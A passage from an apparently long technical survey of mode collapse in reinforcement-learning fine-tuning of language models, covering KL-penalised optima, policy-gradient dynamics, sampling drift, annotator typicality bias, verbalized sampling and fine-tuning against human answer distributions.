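In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had already applied the same formula to differences of opinion. In their example, 51% of people prefer one response to a question and 49% prefer the other. A policy that maximises reward alone would always give the first. They argue that the ideal policy would instead reproduce the split, and show that the standard KL penalty does not generally achieve this, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

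The obstacle is the reference model. For two responses, the odds under the optimal distribution are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward implies at the chosen β. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the second answer in the example to the first. At β = 1, the odds in favour of the first are 6 × (40/60), or 4 to 1, so between the two, the policy gives the second only 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, the reward counts for ten times as much and the second answer gets 91%, far more than the 60% who prefer it. The policy matches that 60% only at a β of about 0.18.

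In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives practically no probability to one of two responses, so the policy practically never produces it, even if a large minority of people prefer it. Lowering β doesn't help that response, because a small β can overcome finite odds only in favor of the response with the higher reward, which is the one the majority prefers. They also prove that the bias remains if the KL is replaced with another divergence from the broad family called f-divergences.

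Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt in a dataset and calculating how the reference model divided its probability between them. Both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B very often assigned nearly all of it to one response, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

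If so, the measurement is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. A long response is improbable partly because the same point could be worded in many other ways. The reference model may assign a much higher probability to one text than to another, yet express the opinions in them about equally often.

### Answers with equal rewards

In mathematics and programming, a checker often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The reward term in the log-ratio is then zero for any two correct answers, so their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the reference model at every β. In the table, the first two answers stay at 6 to 1 from β = 1 down to 0.001. Reducing the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to common ones. Likewise, when a pass-or-fail judge scores an attacker, the optimal distribution leaves a rare kind of successful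 attack as rare, relative to the common kinds, as it was before training.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second way in which the objective calls for narrow output. Under their informal definition, a multimodal solution must give every high-reward response a high probability, so a solution that inherits lopsided probabilities from the reference model does not qualify.

But the optimum only preserves an imbalance that already existed. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that when correct answers have equal rewards, the exact optimum never lowers the probability of any of them. In the example, the first answer rises from 0.6 to 0.857 and the second from 0.1 to 0.143, both at the expense of the wrong answer. PCMD, the chance that two correct answers differ, is 0.24 before and after. Entropy falls because it also counts the wrong answer, and the effective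 number of answers goes from 2.5 to 1.5. Under the first section's definition of mode collapse, none of this is new collapse.

The theory therefore predicts that, when all correct answers earn the same reward, a perfectly trained policy will favor some over others exactly as much as the reference model does. In a relevant experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, in a fixed format that left room for reasoning first. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several random seeds and with values of β that included 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

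Most runs reached a reward close to 1. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, and most of these settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. (GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a modified reward that evens out good answers, and many of those runs kept both numbers.)

How much of this the theory explains depends on how uneven the model's answers were before training. The paper and its appendix say that 1 was more likely, but do not give the ratio. The log-ratio formula also applies to groups of responses whose members all have the same reward, so the wording of the reasoning makes no difference. If 80% of the model's correctly formatted answers were 1s before training, the optimal distribution would keep them at 80% for every β. The theory can therefore explain a policy that answers 1 practically every time only if the model did so nearly every time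 before training.

The minority of runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain, because no value of β makes the optimal distribution favour the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. Something else must have decided the result in at least these runs. The experiment shows that ordinary training collapses on a very simple task, but it is poor evidence that the equal-reward formula explains the collapse.

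### Infinitely many solutions

Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are only 0 or 1 and there is no KL penalty, every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum average reward of 1. The objective therefore has infinitely many solutions and does not favor diverse ones.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the optimal distribution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In the example, that gives 6/7, 1/7 and 0. Dymetman shows that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

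However, the penalty only weakly favors keeping both answers. The filtered distribution has a KL divergence of −ln 0.7, or 0.36, from the reference model, while a policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Dropping the second answer therefore lowers J by only 0.15β. At β = 0.001, that is as much as the policy would lose by making one extra mistake in about 6,500 answers. Any change that reduces mistakes by slightly more than this will raise J, even if it eliminates the second answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly identifies the average-reward term, which the KL penalty merely opposes, as the source of the pressure to collapse.

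So small a β also gains almost nothing in accuracy at the optimum. By Dymetman's formula, the β that makes a fraction μ of the answers correct, when the reference model gets a fraction A right, is

β = 1 / (ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)).

The reference model in the example is right 70% of the time, and a β of about 0.27 is enough to raise that to 99%. To reach 90%, the required β is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right 50% of the time. Dymetman recommends choosing the accuracy first and calculating β from it, since the same β has different effects on different models.

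### Forward and reverse KL

Many textbook accounts would attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The standard penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses, whereas the forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak ("mode-seeking"), while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both ("mass-covering"). It seems to follow that a forward KL penalty would keep a policy diverse.

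GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this does not carry over. The contrast depends on the bell curve being too simple to have two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match the whole distribution, and then both divergences are zero. Furthermore, the penalty in J measures the distance from the reference model and not from the optimal distribution, so reversing it changes the optimal distribution itself. With a forward KL penalty, the solution is

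π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This comes from setting the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) equal to zero, subject to that condition.

Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the first two answers in the example again stay at a ratio of 6 to 1. When the second earns 1.1, the three probabilities at β = 0.1 are 49.6%, 47.7% and 2.7%. At β = 0.001, the second answer gets 99.4%. The first would still appear about once in 170 responses, whereas under the reverse KL it would never be seen. The forward KL therefore also has a narrow solution when β is small, but it narrows much more slowly. The drawback is that wrong answers also survive for longer.

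GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, training with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed distribution. Minimising the forward KL to π* would require supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which are generally unavailable, though fine-tuning a model on its own best outputs comes close. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that some GRPO training may have used a forward KL by accident, because of how GRPO estimates the penalty.

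Other researchers still think the direction matters a great deal. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a neglected key to the loss of diversity. According to Dymetman, the forward KL and another alternative improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds in their experiments.

The disagreement is partly about how flexible language models are. GX-Chen and colleagues assume they can match the optimal distribution. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can represent the filtered distribution. But always giving one correct answer is easy, because the model only has to learn which token comes next at each step. If the model can't represent the optimal distribution and β is small, the best policy available may be one that repeats a few safe answers.

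Dymetman shows this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 are correct. The policy chooses the last digit knowing only the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule itself. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. Policies of the same form can come much closer to the filtered distribution, but the one with the lowest forward KL is correct only about 39% of the time.

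This toy model is severely restricted, since a real language model can look back at every earlier token. Dymetman therefore tried a policy that could see both earlier digits and so represent the filtered distribution exactly. At small values of β it still collapsed when training began from the reference model, because the strong initial push towards correct answers drove it to a single sequence before it neared the optimum. The collapse was much less severe when training began from a policy already trained at a moderate β. The objective was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the path training took.

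## The case that the learning process narrows output further

The optimal distribution keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Yet in almost all of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, and how badly Dymetman's toy policy collapsed depended on where training began. Several researchers therefore look for a cause in the training steps as well as in the optimal distribution.

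### An early lead that grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training reinforces an output more often if the policy already produces it more often. Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. A typical batch of ten samples contains the first answer four times, the second twice and the third four times. The average reward is 0.6, so each correct sample has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one has −0.6. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but training reinforces the first four times and the second twice.

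Training changes the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to two logits leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. Here the first answer's logit rises by 4 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.16 and the second's by 0.08, so the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows.

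Sinha and colleagues state this as a theorem. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. In words, each outcome's logit moves at a rate equal to its advantage multiplied by its probability, and the log-ratio changes by the difference. The theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised kind of training with infinitely small steps and exact averages over all outcomes instead of samples. In the example the rate is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. The first answer is only twice as likely as the second, but its probability grows nearly four times as fast.

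### How fast the lead grows

Sinha and colleagues go on to say that the log-ratio then increases linearly, so that the ratio itself grows exponentially. Their theorem doesn't imply this. The advantage of either correct answer is 1 − (p₁ + p₂), which is just p₃, the probability of the wrong one. The rate is therefore

p₃·(p₁ − p₂),

and it fades as the failures disappear. When every answer is correct, no answer is better than average and the exact gradient is zero.

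The paper does not solve this case, so the calculation that follows is not its own. Under the same assumptions, the probability of the wrong answer obeys

dp₃/dt = −p₃²·[(1 − p₃)² + p₁² + p₂²].

Late in training the bracket approaches 2, so p₃ is about 1/(2t). The log-ratio then also grows at a rate of about 1/(2t), which integrates to half the logarithm of t. The ratio therefore grows like the square root of training time, so a hundred times as much training multiplies it by about ten. The table gives the numerical solution, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Its last column is PCMD, the chance that two correct answers differ.

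| Wrong answers | Time | Ratio of first answer to second | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 7 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 62 | 8.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 540 | 23 | 0.08 |

If the initial rate of 0.08 had persisted, the ratio would have been nearly 300 by time 62. The effect is still substantial, since the optimal distribution would have kept PCMD at 0.44 in every row. But it is gradual, and the second answer still makes up about 4% of the correct ones at 99.9% accuracy.

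Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive similar equations for GRPO and find that the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the other correct ones, while the probabilities of the wrong answers become more equal as they shrink. GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the updates when failures are rare, and the ratio in the example then grows in proportion to t instead of its square root. But because the division scales every outcome's update by the same factor, the policy follows the same path at a different speed, and the ratio at 99% accuracy is still 8.1. Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python code, but they tracked its accuracy and not the variety of its solutions, so only the mathematics supports their winner-take-all result.

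All these equations give each outcome its own logit, but a language model doesn't have a separate logit for each outcome. If each correct answer had a thousand equally likely wordings, each with its own logit, every wording would have a thousandth of the answer's probability, and the initial rate would drop from 0.08 to 0.00008. In a real model, the wordings share parameters, so reinforcing one usually raises others too. Rad and colleagues assume that the wordings cluster into a few "reasoning modes", each of which behaves like a single outcome. How fast a lead grows in practice depends on how well that assumption holds.

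### The optimiser and the KL penalty

The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes the effect as a log-ratio that changes linearly with the difference in reward, and says that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. The linear relationship holds for natural policy gradient, which is not the algorithm in their theorem. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, not the logits. This removes the factor p from the update, so the log-ratio changes at the rate a_i − a_j, the difference between the two rewards.

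Under that rule, the ratio grows exponentially if the rewards are unequal and stays the same if they are equal. Rad and colleagues show the same for a method that penalises each step's KL divergence from the previous policy. The method multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage, so two answers with equal advantages stay in proportion. The growth of an early lead between equally good answers is therefore a property of ordinary policy gradients, and a different optimiser can avoid it without changing the reward.

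Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds regardless of a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding a penalty changes the objective. In effect, it replaces each reward r_i with

r_i − β log(p_i/π_ref,i),

so an answer loses reward as it becomes more common than it was in the reference model. The flow stops only when all the effective rewards are equal, which happens at the optimal distribution. If training in the example starts from the reference model, the two correct answers eventually return to a ratio of 2 to 1. With a penalty, then, the lead is temporary.

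It can still outlast training. At β = 0.001, if the policy has reached the row of the table with 1% wrong answers, the reward pushes the ratio up about 25 times as strongly as the penalty pulls it down. Training that stops there leaves the policy narrower than the objective's optimum. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be about four times as strong as the reward at the same point, so the policy would not have drifted that far.

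An experiment by Sinha and colleagues fits this account. They trained a policy to move through a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO with an entropy bonus, which on its own favours spreading evenly over the 42 paths and so reaching the easier endpoint 83% of the time. The policy found both endpoints early but ended up going to the easier one nearly 100% of the time. That is narrower than its objective would suggest, so something in the learning process probably contributed. But the policy learned from random samples, so the experiment doesn't separate the growth of a lead from the effects of chance.

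### Equally good answers lost by chance

Real training estimates each update from a few samples. If two correct answers are equally likely, only 27% of groups with eight correct samples split evenly between them. In the rest, one answer gets more reinforcement than the other. The next group is sampled from the changed policy, and no term in the reward corrects the imbalance.

Rad and colleagues compare this process to genetic drift, in which one of two equally useful gene variants can disappear from a small population by chance. In their model, the size of the random fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples per group, so quadrupling the group size halves them.

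Drift and the growth of a lead can combine. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a policy that starts by giving several equally rewarded tokens equal probability. The exact gradient would preserve this balance, but a single sampled update raises the probability of one token and lowers the others. Averaging over more samples reduces this noise without removing it. Once the probabilities are uneven, even the exact gradient does not move them back towards balance.

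A minority of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number 2. The objective cannot explain these runs, and neither can exact gradient flow, which always increases the initially more likely answer's advantage over an equally rewarded rival. Sampling noise can explain them, because it sometimes puts the less likely answer ahead early on.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of drift. It treats planning as finding a route through a network. A one-layer transformer receives a start and a destination in a random network of 100 nodes and writes out a path. A valid path earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With these rewards and no KL penalty, each update is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths that the model has just generated.

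Wang and colleagues prove that diversity keeps falling, on average, even after the model has stopped making mistakes. The expected change in every logit is then zero, so training does not systematically favor any correct step, and the fall comes entirely from noise. If a policy splits its choices evenly between two correct steps, for example, a random shift toward either one makes it less diverse.

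To test this, they drew 100 paths for each pair of points and counted the distinct correct ones. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and stayed there, but the count kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Continued training also reduced its accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept more of its variety but made more mistakes on the training pairs. The theory explains this trade-off because the distribution where training settles has the same form as the optimal distribution, with each step's chance of leading to a valid path in place of the reward.

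The proof depends on rewarding each correct path without subtracting an average reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a group in which every sample is correct does not change the policy. Drift under GRPO should therefore stop on prompts that the model always gets right. The planning result is good evidence that noise alone can destroy variety, but GRPO would probably not reproduce the long decline in variety at perfect accuracy.

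### Correct answers that no sample contains

Sampling can also cause training to treat a correct answer as wrong. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a simplified procedure that draws one batch from the starting model, gives the correct answers in it a reward of 1 and treats everything else as worth 0, including correct answers that don't appear in the batch. They prove that the more probable a correct answer is at the start, the more likely training is to reinforce it, and call this selection bias.

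In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, a batch of eight misses the first answer 1.7% of the time and the second 17% of the time. If a batch misses only the second, that answer's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.00002 in the optimal distribution for the estimated rewards at β = 0.1. Actual training keeps drawing new batches, so a later one may contain the missing answer if that answer's probability hasn't already fallen too far. The bias is probably most serious for rare answers, since an answer with a probability of 1% is absent from 92% of batches of eight.

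Gai and colleagues also identify a "reinforcement bias", in which, if all the correct answers are available in training, each gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. The first answer in the example would gain twice as much as the second. Proportional gains keep the ratio at 2 to 1, so the result restates a property of the optimal distribution and does not show further narrowing among correct answers.

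### Entropy and covariance

Much of the experimental work on this question tracks entropy, which is easier to measure than the number of distinct solutions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive an approximate formula for how one update changes it:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π·A),

where η is the learning rate, π is the probability of an action (a token or a whole response) and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the actions that the policy already favours also tend to have high advantages. Reinforcing those makes the policy more certain and lowers its entropy, whereas reinforcing a rare action raises it. For natural policy gradient the formula has A in place of π·A.

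Cui and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. In a separate run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the entropy loss. They also fitted performance R to entropy H with the equation R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data, and they describe the policy as trading entropy for reward. They note that other groups, using different models or off-policy data, have seen different patterns.

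These results show when a policy becomes more certain, but not which answers it stops producing. Entropy can even rise while the variety of correct answers falls. At the start of the three-answer example, the covariance is −0.013, so entropy rises. The wrong answer is losing probability to both correct ones, which makes the distribution more even, but the first correct answer's lead over the second is already growing.

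Other studies trace the loss of entropy to particular parts of the algorithm. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a bias in clipping, the rule that makes PPO and GRPO ignore further gains from a token once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping takes effect, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

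The researchers could control entropy during training on mathematical problems by adjusting the upper and lower clipping limits separately. But Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping makes no difference to the main trend when steps are small enough. Both results can hold, because practical training takes steps large enough to hit the limits.

### What would separate the two explanations

The disagreement is about whether collapse would persist under perfect optimisation when all correct answers have equal rewards, which depends on what "perfect" means. An optimiser that reached the maximum of an objective with a KL penalty would keep the correct answers in their starting proportions, however small the penalty. One that followed the exact gradient would widen the gap between their probabilities before narrowing it again, perhaps long after anyone had stopped training. Without a penalty,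 every distribution over correct answers scores equally on the objective, so the learning process alone determines which one the policy ends up with. Many of the experiments on reasoning models, including Cui and colleagues', use no KL penalty.

When rewards differ even slightly and β is small, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict narrow output. An experiment to separate them needs exactly equal rewards, a known starting ratio, such as 2 to 1, and a task small enough to calculate the gradient over every possible output. Researchers could then train the same policy with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from groups of samples of different sizes, both with and without a KL penalty, and continue well after accuracy levels off.

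If a lead grows by itself, the ratio should rise under exact gradients without a penalty, and the output that starts ahead should win every time. If chance causes the collapse, the ratio should stay constant under exact gradients, while sampled runs should have different winners and collapse more slowly with larger groups. With a penalty and enough training, exact gradients should return the ratio to 2 to 1. If the policy stayed narrow, that would suggest another cause, such as a model that cannot represent the optimal distribution.

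A version with real language models is also possible, because the checker in d'Aliberti and colleagues' ModeBench identifies which correct solution each answer uses. Researchers would have to record how often the model gave each solution before training.

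## The case that human preferences and training data are the source

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's choices, and those choices may favour narrow output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer familiar text to less familiar text of the same quality, a tendency they call typicality bias. A reward model learns this bias, and training then makes the most conventional responses more common.

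In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all produced the same joke about coffee, word for word. If each model had settled on a joke by chance, the jokes would probably have differed, so the match suggests a common cause. That cause could be biased annotators, but the models also learned from similar web text, and training may have strengthened whichever joke was already the most common.

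### Evidence of typicality bias

The hypothesis comes from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect), and they judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better (processing fluency). Ideas that come to mind easily seem more likely, and people scrutinize information less when it fits their existing beliefs.

To look for the same tendency in preference data, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

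r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the response's real quality, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The log-probability comes from a base model, one trained only to predict text, on the assumption that such a model gives typical text a higher probability.

Zhang and colleagues' main test uses HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then fitted a logistic model that uses the difference within each pair to predict which response people rated as more helpful.

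The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets the higher rating about 59% of the time. With all 28,283 pairs and a control for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

That is a clear correlation, but two equally correct responses can differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be easier for a base model to predict and also more useful to the reader, and its advantage would then appear as bias in the regression.

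In a second test with more data but less control, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets and checked how often a base model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

The differences between datasets fit poorly with an explanation based on human psychology. The rates were 57.5% to 60.2% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the judgements, but only 51.6% to 56.4% in OpenAI's summarisation dataset, where people supplied them. GPT-4 may have picked up the bias from its human annotators, but it is also possible that base models assign higher probability to better text.

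### What the bias does to the optimal distribution

Without the bias, the optimal distribution is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β). The bias adds α log π_ref to the reward, and exp((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimal distribution therefore becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

In the earlier example, two correct answers with equal rewards keep their probability ratio of 6 to 1 for every β. If α/β is 0.5, the ratio rises to 6^1.5, or about 15 to 1, and PCMD, the chance that two sampled correct answers differ, falls from 0.24 to 0.12. If α/β is 1, the ratio rises to 36 to 1.

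When answers are equally good, the annotators' bias favours the one that was already more common, so the answers no longer keep their starting proportions. This strengthens the case that the objective itself favours narrow output. Even a reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce their bias.

It is less clear how much narrowing to expect. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a response of T tokens, that average is the total divided by T, so the corrected exponent is 1 + α/(βT). This correction is not from the paper.

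With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the uncorrected exponent is 6.7, which would turn a 6 to 1 probability ratio between two responses into about 160,000 to 1. For responses of 200 tokens, the corrected exponent is 1.03, and the ratio becomes 6.3 to 1. The bias can still matter, because long texts usually differ in probability by far more than 6 to 1. If one response is one standard deviation more typical than another, its reward is about 0.35 higher, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio between them by 33.

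However, typicality bias cannot be the only cause of mode collapse, because some models have lost variety when a program checked their answers and there were no annotators. This happened to the path-planning model of Wang, Shen and colleagues, and to most of the models that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to output a 1 or a 2.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues derive a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no training. A collapsed model asked for a joke about coffee gives the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different ones. Verbalized sampling requests such a list and has the model state a probability for each response. To get a single response, the user draws one according to those probabilities.

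In theory, such a list could reproduce the reference distribution exactly if the model listed every possible response and stated each one's probability correctly. The proof shows only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to test whether real models come close.

*Verbalized Sampling* covers about ten models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For creative writing, each method produced 30 responses per prompt, and the two list methods produced them five at a time. The table gives the mean cosine distance between responses as a percentage, with a quality score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in brackets.

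| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (61.9) | 18.3 (61.2) | 21.9 (61.0) |
| Stories | 22.2 (59.3) | 29.6 (56.9) | 34.7 (56.5) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (84.0) | 58.8 (82.8) | 62.5 (82.8) |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and lowered average quality by one to three points. GPT-4.1 mini's quality score for stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. When the model reasoned before writing its list, diversity rose further for poems and stories, and the quality of the poems was higher than with direct requests.

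Other tasks gave similar results. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times and named only two states. With verbalized sampling it named 20, and California came up five times. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths problems each by direct requests, plain lists and verbalized sampling, and used them to fine-tune a small Qwen model. Its average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 26.1% with problems from direct requests, 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling reduced refusals of harmful requests by less than a percentage point.

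Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. In the table, the plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain in diversity. On 40 questions with many valid answers, direct requests found 10% of the answers, plain lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) leaves verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, also asking for probabilities raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for Llama 8B but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

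Two results suggest that the probabilities do add something. Human raters scored the variety of stories at 2.74 on a four-point scale when the stories were requested one at a time, 2.76 when they were requested as a plain list, and 3.06 with verbalized sampling, though they rated only 30 pairs per method. Zhang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that two models gave for US states with how often the states appear as answers in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.14 for GPT-4.1's stated probabilities and 0.44 for a plain list, which treats all fifty states as equally likely. They describe this second comparison as a proof of concept on a toy task.

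### What the success of a prompt proves

A prompt cannot add knowledge of jokes to a model, so the variety it brings out must still be in the weights. The clearest evidence comes from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released intermediate versions. When the model was asked directly for a poem, story or other output, diversity was 22.5% before post-training and 5.3% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the post-DPO diversity to about 15%, two-thirds of the original level.

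Rewording a request doesn't recover all the lost diversity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a trained model's layers with their pretrained versions. In its tests on open-ended questions, this increased diversity in all three model families, even when every model already used verbalized sampling.

None of this shows that annotators caused the collapse. Asking for a list of five different jokes would work just as well if sampling noise, the growth of an early lead or a very small β had caused it, since the other jokes may still be in the weights in each case. The success of verbalized sampling is evidence that the variety is still in the model, and the HelpSteer regression is evidence that a bias exists, but only the derivation connects that bias to the loss of variety.

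A direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting model, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with the same reward model after subtracting the typicality term from its scores. If the second policy stayed much more varied at the same quality, that would be good evidence that annotators' preference for typical text causes mode collapse.

### Models that are too varied

Training data also affects diversity through supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preferences at all. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured diversity against a human population instead of against an ideal of maximum variety. Their measure is the collision ratio,

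R = Σ q(a)² / Σ p(a)²,

where q(a) is the model's probability of answer a and p(a) is the share of people who give it. The numerator is the chance that two of the model's answers match, and the denominator is the same chance for two people. At R = 2, the model effectively has half as many answers as the population. Below 1, it is more varied than the people it is supposed to imitate, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

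They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and the model's probabilities for the answer options gave q. They also had the models write 32 programs for each of about 2,600 contest problems, and compared the structural similarity of those programs with that of accepted human solutions. The table gives median ratios before and after fine-tuning on the full set of human answers or programs, with the range over the three surveys.

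| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Programs, before | Programs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05 to 2.42 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 to 2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 to 2.02 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Qwen3.5 4B was too uniform on the surveys and too varied on the programs, so neither error is a fixed property of the model. Fine-tuning reduced both. On the surveys, it also reduced the median share of probability on the wrong options, from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. The ratio alone would not show this, because a model that splits 70/30 the wrong way round still has the right amount of variety, and so a ratio of 1.

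The evidence of excess variety is weaker than the evidence of collapse. The comparison includes any program that Python can parse, whether or not it solves the problem. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's outputs and 43.1% of Qwen3.5 2B's could be parsed. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from programs that are wrong in different ways.

Fine-tuning on a small training set can move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B began with a nearly perfect ratio of 0.99 on one survey, and early fine-tuning raised it to 2.22. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level.

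Skobelev and colleagues explain this by splitting the average error into parts. Suppose people divide evenly between two answers, and models trained on different small samples learn splits of 70/30 or 30/70. The models are right on average, but two answers from any one of them match 58% of the time instead of 50%. Random error always narrows output this way. Error inherited from the starting model can either narrow output or widen it. If people split 70/30 and a model that started at 50/50 has only reached 60/40, two of its answers match 52% of the time instead of 58%, so its output is too varied.

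They also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL(p, q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. Supervised fine-tuning reduces an estimate of this divergence, so with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, both errors should disappear.

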